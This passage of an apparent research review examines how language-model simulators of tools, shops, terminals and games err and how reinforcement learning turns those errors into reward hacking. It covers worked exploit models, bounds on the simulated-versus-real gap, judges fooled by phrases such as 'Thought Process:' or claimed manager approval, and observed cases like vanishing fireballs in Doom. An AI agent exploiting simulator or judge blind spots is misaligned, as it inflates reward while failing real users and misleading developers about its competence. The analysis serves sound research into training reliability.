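Four of the seven models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini) often made silent errors, in which the state is wrong but the reply is correct. Liu and colleagues report that, for calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of these models' state errors were silent. Their detailed tables imply a higher share, at least 61% to 75%.

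The share was much lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, but mainly because of formatting. The tools return a structured record with a success flag and a message, and these two models often wrote only the message. The researchers suggest that such models may be safer simulators because their mistakes are easier to detect. This is doubtful, since the formatting was often wrong when the state was right. On rejected calls, for example, Claude got the state right every time but matched the reply only 15% of the time. A mismatched reply is therefore weak evidence of an error in the state, and during training there is usually no real reply to compare with.

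### How far to trust the low scores

Some of the failures are weak evidence of a poor simulator. In calls with three or more changes, between 23% and 28% of the failures involved a timestamp or another value that exists only once the program runs. Even if all of those failures counted as correct, the six models in that analysis would have got the state right in only about 30% to 42% of these calls.

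Extended reasoning did not help much either. With it switched on, the seven models scored 19% to 25% on calls that changed the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 10% to 19%. The share of Claude's replies that matched rose from 12% to 61% on these calls, but its state predictions improved by only about two points.

In a benchmark group of 25 calls, a single answer moves the score by four points, and some groups with more than seven changes have only four to six calls. The researchers therefore built a larger set with 100 calls for every number of changes from 0 to 12. Scores on this set were 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two and 1% to 6% for five, so the steep decline is not due to small samples.

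Config Match shows that language models are bad at working out everything an action changes, but it does not measure how often simulators make errors in training. Most of the simulators in the previous section write only the observation and never list changes to a database. A model that leaves a change off such a list might still answer a later lookup correctly, because the confirmation is in the transcript. However, simulators used in training rarely receive the tool's source code or the complete state, which may make them less accurate.

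Liu and colleagues argue that silent errors would build up during training and bias the agent's behaviour. They infer this from the simulators' mistakes, since they did not train an agent.

### Training a small model to track changes

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 tool calls from environments outside the benchmark. Its Config Match score was 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without extended reasoning and 43.5% for the best with it. The difference between 45.3% and 42.3% is only 12 calls out of 400, but performing about as well as the best large models is notable for a model this small.

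As the table shows, the small model did best on calls with one to four changes. It was no better than the others on calls with five or six, and it did worse than six of the seven large models on calls with seven or more.

A version trained only on calls that changed the state scored 47.5% on Config Match, higher than the 45.3% the paper describes as its best result. But that version got the reply wrong for every call that changed nothing, often by writing a success message where the tool should have returned an error. The researchers preferred the training mix that also included rejected calls and lookups. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples did not help, and in a test with 5,000 examples it lowered Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%.

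Liu and colleagues also substituted the small model for the larger models that EnvScaler uses to build environments. The number of environments that passed EnvScaler's quality check rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by more than 90%. They acknowledge that this evaluation is partly circular, because the small model's training data resemble the data used in the quality check.

The researchers' approach depends on giving the simulator the current state and the tool's code at every step, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from the transcript. A developer who has both could usually just run the code. The researchers say their results would need separate confirmation for proprietary systems whose code outsiders can't see.

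### Judging predictions against real responses

AgentWorldBench, the test that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*, evaluates simulators in conditions closer to those in training. The Qwen team recorded five strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and cut the recordings into 2,170 samples. The samples cover the same seven kinds of environment that the team's own simulator was built for. The simulator being tested gets the task's instructions and the history so far, and writes the next observation. The history averages 12,900 tokens for terminals and 59,300 for MCP tools.

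A judge, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real observation and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of five dimensions:

- *Format* is whether the layout is right, for example the structure of an API response.
- *Factuality* is whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct.
- *Consistency* is whether the prediction agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- *Realism* is whether it behaves like the real system and gives plausible values.
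- *Quality* is whether it is complete without being too long.

The team averages the five scores and rescales the average to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were correct.

The judge's task is easier because it sees the real observation and does not have to work out what a terminal or shop would have returned. Its grading is still more lenient than an exact-match test. Details that no simulator could predict need only be plausible, as explained in the first section, so a simulated process number of 42731 is as good as the real 18204. The judge can also deduct just a point or two for a small mistake that would make the whole prediction fail an exact-match test.

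The judge receives only the observation, so it also misses errors that don't appear in it. In the login example, three models wrote a perfect reply but left the user unverified, and a judge comparing replies would have found nothing wrong.

The choice of judge affects the scores more than the ranking. The Qwen team tried three judges. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

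The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld narrowly led with an average of 58.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.25. Qwen-AgentWorld's developers designed the test and had also used the same five dimensions to reward the simulator during training. When they replaced the five-part scoring with checks that relied mainly on programs, GPT-5.4 led with 72.93, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 67.57 and Qwen-AgentWorld with 67.12. The paper's text incorrectly describes Qwen-AgentWorld as second on these checks, although it is fourth in the paper's table.

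The evidence that specialised training helps is stronger. Before this training, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 54.74 with the judge and 60.04 on the program-based checks, and training improved both scores. The smaller model gained more, rising from 47.73 to 56.39 with the judge and from 48.21 to 57.28 on the checks.

Some of this skill carries over between environments. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The team concludes that the model learned general rules about how environments respond to actions. But the improvements appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may also have learned what kind of answer the judge preferred.

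### Search, websites and long sessions

Simulated search was the weakest domain, with a best score of 37.82. Websites were the second weakest, at 54.66. The best scores in the other domains ranged from about 59 for terminals to 70 for MCP tools and desktop operating systems. Search results depend on the contents of the web, which change constantly and which no model knows completely. All three judges also rated Factuality the weakest of the five dimensions.

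Yet agents trained on simulated search showed some of the clearest gains described in the previous section when they later used the real web. They were learning to write queries and combine results, and their reward was based on answers the researchers already knew. A simulator can evidently get many facts wrong and still be useful if neither the skill nor the reward depends on those facts.

Terminals are different because a command can change what later commands return. Simulators can be very careful about this. In one example, Qwen-AgentWorld had to predict the output of a command that counts the bytes in a file whose contents had appeared several turns earlier. It counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and got the correct answer, 53.

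The program-based checks show that such care is not typical. Some test whether a simulator keeps track of earlier changes, such as a file that the agent wrote and later reads back. In terminal sessions, the best model passed 56.1% of these tests, while GPT-5.4 passed 88.7% of the tests of whether a terminal reports an error when it should. Like Config Match, these results suggest that simulators are worse at tracking changes than at writing a convincing response.

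### Replaying simulated rollouts

Both benchmarks give the simulator a correct starting point for each prediction. When it is used to train an agent, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations.

The researchers used five text environments. In ALFWorld the agent does household tasks, in SciWorld it carries out simple laboratory experiments, and in TextWorld it plays text adventures. WebShop is the replica of an online shop that DreamGym also used, and StableToolBench consists of single API calls. The researchers recorded 40,000 rollouts of GPT-4o in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and took 160,000 existing examples for StableToolBench. They then fine-tuned small open models to predict the environment's next response and whether the task was complete,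 and counted a prediction as correct only if both matched exactly.

The table compares the best result from a general model, given at most three examples in its prompt, with the result from a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
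| TextWorld (adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (API calls) | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning made the simulator almost perfect in the household and laboratory environments. These follow a limited set of rules, which the simulator learned from about 20,000 rollouts, whereas its accuracy on API calls was still improving at 160,000 examples. The researchers also gave the simulator the starting state, including things the agent could not see, in the household and laboratory environments only, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the high accuracy came from simple rules and how much from this extra information.

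Some of the prompted models' errors were differences in wording. GPT-5 matched 13.1% of the laboratory's responses with no examples and 49.4% with three. Three examples cannot teach a model much science, so the improvement probably came from seeing how the environment phrases its responses.

The last column of the table measures whole rollouts. An agent first attempts the tasks in the simulator. The researchers then replay its actions in the real environment, where the agent gets no chance to adapt if something turns out differently. The *consistency ratio* is

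CR = W2R / Real

where W2R is the success rate of the replayed actions and Real is the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator work as often as actions chosen in the real environment. In the shop, for example, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks when it worked there directly, but its replayed actions completed only 16.5%, so the ratio was 0.56. The figures in the table cover seven agents. With a fine-tuned Llama model as the simulator, the ratios were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

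A high ratio does not rule out false successes, because it leaves out the success rate that the simulator reported. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded at every task in the Qwen simulator, but its actions succeeded at only 69.4% of the tasks when replayed. The simulator can also be too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.6% of the laboratory tasks according to the simulator, but 58.0% on replay.

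The shop's ratio was low mostly because the simulator had to invent the list of products in the search results, and actions based on that list often failed in the real shop. When Li and colleagues began the rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depended on the agent. In the shop, with the same Qwen simulator, it was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, which completed only 6% of tasks in the real shop. The researchers explain that weaker agents take actions that rarely appear in GPT-4o's recordings, so the simulator has not learned how to respond to them. More varied recordings helped in the laboratory, where a simulator trained on recordings of four other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

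This could be a problem for reinforcement learning, because an agent may start out weak and has to try unusual actions to improve. A simulator trained on a single capable agent may be least accurate when the agent is exploring. The tests did not follow an agent through training, so they do not measure how large this effect would be.

### How errors add up over a rollout

Even a small error rate per step can introduce errors into many long rollouts. If a simulator gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, about 36% of 20-step rollouts would be free of errors. At 99%, about 82% would be. Reaching 90% would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

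Real errors are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder to simulate than others. Suppose that half of all rollouts involve only lookups, which the simulator always gets right, and the other half involve only updates, which it gets right 90% of the time. Average accuracy is 95%, and 56% of 20-step rollouts are free of errors, more than if errors were independent. But all the errors are in the update rollouts, which contain two each on average, so an agent that needs practice at updates will encounter errors in most of its rollouts.

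Errors also lead to more errors, because the simulator works out the current state from the transcript. Once it has written that a refunded order still counts as paid, it is likely to repeat this at the next lookup. The single-step scores above cannot measure this effect, because researchers restore the correct history before every prediction. Measuring it requires letting the simulator continue from its own output, as WebEvolver did with a web simulator in a test described in the section on look-ahead.

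But many errors do no harm. In TextWorld, the fine-tuned simulator matched the real response only 70.6% of the time, yet the actions agents chose in the simulator, when replayed in the real game, succeeded 92% as often as actions chosen in the real game. If every mismatch ruined a rollout and mismatches were independent, only about 18% of five-step rollouts would avoid failure. Li and colleagues point out that the same situation in TextWorld can be described in several ways, so an exact match counts some correct predictions as errors. Other errors are harmless because the agent never uses the wrong detail, as is probably true of a verification time that is 34 seconds late.

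The shop's simulator matched the real response more often than TextWorld's did, 79.1% of the time, but its consistency ratio was only 0.67. Many of its errors were in the search results, and an agent that chooses a product the real shop does not list cannot complete the purchase, even if the other pages are accurate.

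## How does training turn a simulator's mistakes into reward?

The harm a simulator's error does depends on how often the agent encounters it, and training changes how often that happens. If an error raises the reward, training makes the behaviour that triggered it more common, so an error that affects one rollout in a hundred at the start can affect nearly all of them by the end.

### From a lucky error to a habit

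Suppose the shop's real software rejects refunds on orders that are still in transit. The agent has to look up the order, notice its status and cancel the delivery with a different tool. But the simulator usually confirms a refund for any order. An untrained agent occasionally skips the lookup and calls the refund tool. The simulator confirms the refund, and the judge scores the rollout as a success. If that score is above its group's average, GRPO makes the actions in the rollout more likely. The next batch then contains slightly more unchecked refunds, which earn slightly more reward.

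The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat or know that the shop is simulated. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of training to natural selection, because behaviours that score above the average become more common and the rest die out. Their analysis also implies that training cannot amplify a behaviour the agent never tries, so the agent must first hit the simulator's error by chance.

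Errors against the agent have the opposite effect. If the simulator wrongly rejects a valid action, the agent gets a low score and learns to avoid that action, so the errors that still affect the rollouts are the ones in the agent's favor. Suppose an agent uses two methods equally often, and both work 60% of the time in reality. The simulator reports 90% success for one and 30% for the other, so its average is correct. Once training has eliminated the lower-scoring method, the simulator reports 90% success when the real figure is still 60%. The agent has also unlearned a method that worked, and this loss doesn't show up in the reward.

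As its behaviour changes, the agent also reaches situations that were not in the simulator's training data and that nobody has checked. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues call the resulting divergence from any real environment "hallucination drift".

*Verifiers*, the programs or models that check an agent's answers, have a similar problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They conclude that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how many exploitable errors a verifier makes in training, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

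### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the honest strategy is to follow the proper procedure for orders in transit, which succeeds 60% of the time in both the simulator and the real shop. The exploit is to request a refund immediately. This always fails in the real shop, but the simulator confirms the refund 90% of the time. At first the agent uses the exploit in 1% of rollouts.

In the simplest equation for natural selection, the logarithm of the odds between two behaviours changes at a rate equal to the difference in their scores. Here the difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^0.3, or about 1.35. After n updates, the exploit's share x of all rollouts satisfies

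x/(1 − x) = (0.01/0.99) · e^(0.3n)

Simulated success is 0.6(1 − x) + 0.9x, and real success is 0.6(1 − x).

| Updates | Share of rollouts using the exploit | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 48% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.90 | under 0.01 |

An accuracy check before training might find nothing wrong. Only 0.9% of the initial rollouts are false successes, so a developer who replayed 100 rollouts in the real shop would have a 40% chance of seeing none. After ten updates, the agent seems to be improving because its simulated score has risen by five points, but its real success rate has fallen by nearly ten points.

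Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward and correctness move apart like this. Let p be the share of rollouts that earn reward and q the share of those that are false successes. Real success is then p(1 − q). Reward rises while real success falls whenever

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

and p is increasing. In the example, p rises from 0.60 to 0.74 over the first 15 updates, but q rises from 1.5% to 58%.

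They identify two forces behind the growth of q. First, false successes contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the rewarded rollouts, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, learning the right behaviour can also make the wrong one more likely. An agent that learns to issue refunds instead of only apologising will do better, but it may also start refunding orders in transit. This second force can also make the exploit less likely, for example if the agent is learning to look up every order.

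Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone which rewarded answers are wrong, or whether any are. Their proof concerns verifiers, but the same argument applies to simulators. If one real shop accepted refunds on orders in transit and another rejected them, training in the same simulator would produce the same record for both. Spotting the forbidden refunds requires information from outside the training process, such as the shop's rules.

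The worked example assumes that the honest strategy never improves, whereas a real agent would get better at cancelling deliveries. If the honest strategy's success rate rose above 90% before the exploit took over, training would start to eliminate the exploit. If the simulator confirmed the exploit only half the time, the exploit would score lower than the honest strategy, and training would eliminate it from the start.

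Rad and colleagues derive a separate growth equation for GRPO. With the numbers used here, the exploit's odds grow nearly 30 times more slowly when it makes up 1% of behaviour than when it makes up 50%. The exploit would therefore stay rare for longer and then spread more suddenly.

Chance also affects whether and when reward hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to code and found that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking takes over. The timing varied considerably between training recipes and even between repeated runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on mathematics ten times against the same judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

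### How large can the gap become?

A standard result limits the difference between simulated and real success when each rollout scores 0 or 1. If rollouts have H steps, then

|simulated success − real success| ≤ H × ε

where ε is the simulator's average error per step in the situations the agent visits. The error is the *total variation distance* between the simulator's possible responses and the real environment's, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the simulator confirms a refund 90% of the time and the real shop never does, the distance at that step is 0.9.

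The bound holds because a real rollout can be turned into a simulated one by replacing its steps one at a time, from the beginning. Each replacement can change the probability of success by at most the simulator's average error at that step, so replacing all H steps changes it by at most the sum of the H errors. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of this result, the *simulation lemma*, that also averages the error over what the agent does in the simulator. The bound assumes that success is defined the same way in the real and simulated environments. If the judge also misreads some simulated rollouts, the share it misreads has to be added to the bound.

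With 20 steps and an average error of 1%, simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. With an average error of 5%, the limit is 100 points, which is true of any two success rates. Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this simple bound is loose for large errors because it keeps adding errors for rollouts that have already gone wrong. If the error is at most ε at every step, the simulated and real distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^H after H steps, so the gap is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. For 20 steps, this limits the gap to about 18 points at 1% error and 64 points at 5%.

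Even the sharper bound can be far too pessimistic for text. A simulator that generates a different reference number for every refund has a total variation distance of nearly 1 from the real shop, even though the number doesn't affect the outcome. The bound is useful only if ε excludes such details.

A more serious problem is that ε depends on the agent. Suppose the rollouts in the worked example have ten steps and the simulator is wrong only about refunds on orders in transit. Before training, 1% of rollouts contain that step, so ε is 0.01 × 0.9/10, or 0.0009. H × ε is then 0.009, which equals the initial gap between simulated and real success. After 30 updates, almost 99% of rollouts contain the step, so ε is 0.089 and the gap is 0.89. The simulator has not changed, but its average error has grown about a hundredfold because the agent now reaches that step in almost every rollout.

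*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a form of the lemma with one term for the simulator's error on recorded data and another for how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the recorded behaviour. Testing the simulator before training measures only its error on the recorded data.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) expresses the same dependence with a coverage constant κ, which multiplies the bound. κ is the largest factor by which any agent of interest visits a situation more often than it appears in the test data. In the worked example, κ is about 99. If the recordings contain no refunds on orders in transit, κ is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

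Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that an agent learns to repeat. They also prove that the worst possible gap is limited by how much error an agent could encounter if it sought only the simulator's errors. An ordinary agent seeks reward, so it is drawn only to errors that increase its reward. Dann and colleagues use the error-seeking agent to improve the simulator, as the section on co-evolution discusses.

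### Four ways to earn a false reward

The simplest mistake is an *invented success message*, where the agent makes a request that the real system would reject and the simulator confirms it. A simulator trained mostly on successful calls is especially likely to do this, as Liu and colleagues found with the model they trained only on calls that changed the state. The agent then has no reason to learn the checks that would have prevented the rejection.

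With a *lost or unenforced constraint*, the simulator fails to apply a rule or an earlier change, even though each reply may look correct on its own. For example, it might accept a one-time password that a customer has already used, or allow a second refund on the same order. The same kind of error can hurt the agent, as when the simulator treats it as logged out after a successful login. Training makes the agent avoid situations where the error lowers its reward and return to those where the error raises it. Spotting this kind of exploit can be hard because it may require comparing replies many turns apart.

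A judge can also give a false reward when it accepts a false statement in the transcript without checking it, whether the statement came from the agent or the simulator. Gupta and Joshi report that judges based on language models tend to accept too much. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept a single colon as an answer. In one training run against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

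Finally, the simulator may *react to wording* that the real system would ignore. A real refund API uses the order number and the amount, and only stores the text in the "reason" field. A language model simulating the API also processes that text, and may be more likely to confirm a refund if the agent writes "already approved by the manager".

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports signs of this with simulated users. An agent that practised with a very predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than one that practised with a more varied user. But the first agent's real competence at the task got worse. The paper suggests it had learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies.

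These routes can combine. If the agent claims to have approval, the simulator might ignore a limit and write a confirmation, which the judge then accepts. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploiting the evaluator, such as a judge, from exploiting the environment, for example by rewriting tests or tampering with logs. The distinction is less clear in a simulated environment, where the agent can change the logs just by writing text that influences the simulator.

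### When one model supplies both the environment and the reward

Some systems use a single model both to simulate the environment and to score the result, as Li, Inan and colleagues did with o4-mini. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) goes further in training research agents. Running an agent's solution is expensive, so a language model predicts the outcome instead, and the training process reads the score from that prediction. The predictor starts as the same model as the agent. The paper acknowledges that training then maximises the predicted score, which can differ from the true one.

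The risk is greater because a model is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. Suppose a simulator wrongly confirms 10% of forbidden refunds and a separate judge misses 10% of these errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of forbidden refunds earn a reward. If one model plays both roles and misapplies the same shop rule each time, the figure could be as high as 10%. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that once the simulator also provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to exploit the simulator's blind spots.

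Using a different model as the judge may help less than this calculation implies. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent ones. A second model that reads the same transcript also has no better access to the truth. A judge is more independent if it has information that did not come from the simulator, such as the shop's rules or the correct answer.

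Training can still work when roles share a model. The agent in TRUSTEE improved, but the judge knew the user's goal and the expected tool calls, so a convincing transcript alone was not supposed to be enough to earn reward. ZeroSearch scored answers against known correct ones, so a false search result could mislead the agent but could not make a wrong answer score as correct.

### When errors are only noise

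Many errors slow learning without teaching the agent anything false. Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the agent's attempt is correct. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on some other property of the attempt, such as a keyword or a skipped check. A systematic error that rewards a wrong attempt is *exploitable* if the agent can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

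Suppose errors are random, and let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward and ρ⁻ the share of correct attempts that do not. A correct attempt then earns more than a wrong one by, on average,

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If 20% of wrong attempts pass and 10% of correct ones fail, J (the pass rate of correct attempts minus that of wrong ones) is 0.7. Correct attempts still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap is smaller than it should be. Rad and colleagues predict that learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Their results from training a small model to write Python matched this prediction.

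Other experiments also found that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to code while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of attempts. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the model scored within about one point of its score with correct rewards. At 30%, it scored within about two points, although larger losses are within the margin of error.

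However, noise can be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues stress that their random reversals do not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots.

The worked example shows why an overall error rate is not enough to predict the outcome. At the start, the simulator rewards every correct rollout and only 2.2% of failed ones, so J is 0.98. If the errors were random, the agent would learn at almost full speed. But all the errors reward the same behaviour, so the agent ends up failing more than 99% of the time.

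An agent can learn to exploit an error that does not occur every time, but only if its choices affect the chance of the error. The simulator in the example rejects the exploit one time in ten, and the agent still learns it. If 5% of requests to a simulated shop time out whatever the agent does, the timeouts are noise. But if the shop wrongly confirms refunds only when the agent skips the lookup, the agent can learn to skip it.

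*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems and a checker that contained deliberate errors. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the results, the model got 85.6% of answers right when trained with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that started with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger word worked only half the time, its advantage was too small for the model to learn to use it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training.

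Errors that occur naturally may do much less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a common set of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass, and found that close to half of the extra reward went to code that was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, which may have made it hard for the model to learn a trick that worked everywhere. By the same reasoning, an agent has little to learn from one wrong product price, but a simulator that confirms refunds without a lookup rewards the same shortcut in every refund task.

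## What exploitation of simulators has been observed?

Researchers have found many simulator errors that an agent could exploit. To show that an agent has learned to exploit one, they also have to show that the behaviour becomes more common during training, raises the simulated reward, and fails in the real environment. The best evidence therefore comes from agents trained in a simulator and then tested outside it. A single rollout in which an agent acts on a false observation is weaker evidence, because the agent may only be responding to what it has just read. The weakest evidence comes from inferring what training would do from a simulator's errors, without training an agent.

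The two clearest cases come from a video game and a walking robot, where the simulators predict numbers and not text.

### Fireballs that vanish

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the scenario.

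They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained two neural networks on them. One compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. The other, the simulator, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player had died, based on the current 64 numbers, the player's action and the simulator's memory of the episode. The agent was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tuned these numbers entirely inside the simulator, favouring the versions that survived longest.

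In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. The simulator is unreliable in situations far from its training data, and the agent can steer towards those situations. The agent also received the simulator's memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

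To make exploitation harder, they varied the simulator's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks among possible outcomes. They trained one agent at each of five temperatures and tested each in 100 rollouts of the real game. The figures after ± show the spread.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
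| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the limit in the simulator but did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10 (the top row), the simulator never reaches the outcomes in which fireballs form, so the monsters don't fire whatever the agent does. Every agent gets a nearly perfect score and training doesn't favour dodging, so the high score isn't evidence of a learned trick. The agent's own movements did make fireballs vanish, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't count how often this happened, and the scores don't separate this effect from the monsters' failure to fire.

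At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The agent trained at this temperature did best in the real game and beat the top score on a public leaderboard, 820, even though its simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters. Simulated scores were highest at 0.10, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

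### A robot that almost never fell in its simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The network describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as the speed of the body and the angle of each joint, and predicts their new values 50 times per simulated second. Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the simulator and confirmed that it matched the developers' code exactly. The only training data available was a 200-second recording of trotting.

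Singh trained one policy in each of three rebuilt simulators and another in the simulator the developers had released. All four were tested in a conventional physics model of the robot that Singh had built by hand.

The policies from the rebuilt simulators earned simulated returns (total rewards) of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for the policy from the released simulator. Returns from different simulators aren't strictly comparable, but fall rates are. The policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. The policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes in the physics model, although later policies trained in that simulator fell more often.

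The recording explains much of this. The robot doesn't fall in any of its 10,000 rows of data, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved far from the recorded gait. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy.

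Singh calls this model exploitation, another name for simulator exploitation. Part of it resembles what happened in the Doom simulator at low temperature, since nothing trains a policy to balance if falling has no consequences. The distance from the training data suggests that the policies also moved towards situations that the simulator gets wrong. But this diagnosis compares finished policies, so it doesn't show how the behaviour spread during training.

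The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes with the same physics model, so a fault in that model alone does not explain the falls. However, Singh did not test a real robot, and the results cover only one gait on flat ground.

In a later experiment, Singh did follow a policy through training. The simulator was trained on 6 million transitions from the physics model, and the reward included a penalty whenever five versions of the simulator's prediction disagreed. Over 2,000 updates, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode immediately. This is reward hacking, but the flaw was more in the balance between reward and penalty than in the simulated physics. The policy could also barely walk at the start, so its real performance had little room to fall. Singh attributes part of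 the failure to two mistakes in training the simulator.

Better predictions did not reliably produce better policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk properly. Tests outside the simulator can also mislead. Singh's first measure of real performance ranked two badly damaged simulators third and fourth out of nine because their policies stood still and so never fell. Singh then added a score for how well the robot follows commands.

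### Ten points for dancing

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, give an example from a simulator that writes text. A language model plays better when its prompt contains a record of its earlier attempts at the same task, but the improvement disappears when the record is removed. To make the improvement last, they used the model with the record as a *teacher* and fine-tuned a *student*, the same model without the record, to make the teacher's decisions.

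The researchers compared three ways to give the teacher situations in which to make decisions in text-adventure games. In the first, the teacher made up to 100 decisions, and a language model simulated the game's response between them. In the second, the teacher made two decisions with one simulated response between them. In the third, there was no simulator, and the teacher made a single decision at each point in a recording of the real game. The teacher and the simulator were the same model with different prompts.

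In a simulated rollout of a game called *Detective*, the teacher was in a closet and tried dancing as a silly action. The simulator output "You can't dance here", followed by a ten-point increase in the score. The teacher inferred that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next. In another rollout, the simulator continued past its description of the closet and wrote the player's next move, taking a pistol, so the transcript contained an action that the teacher had not chosen.

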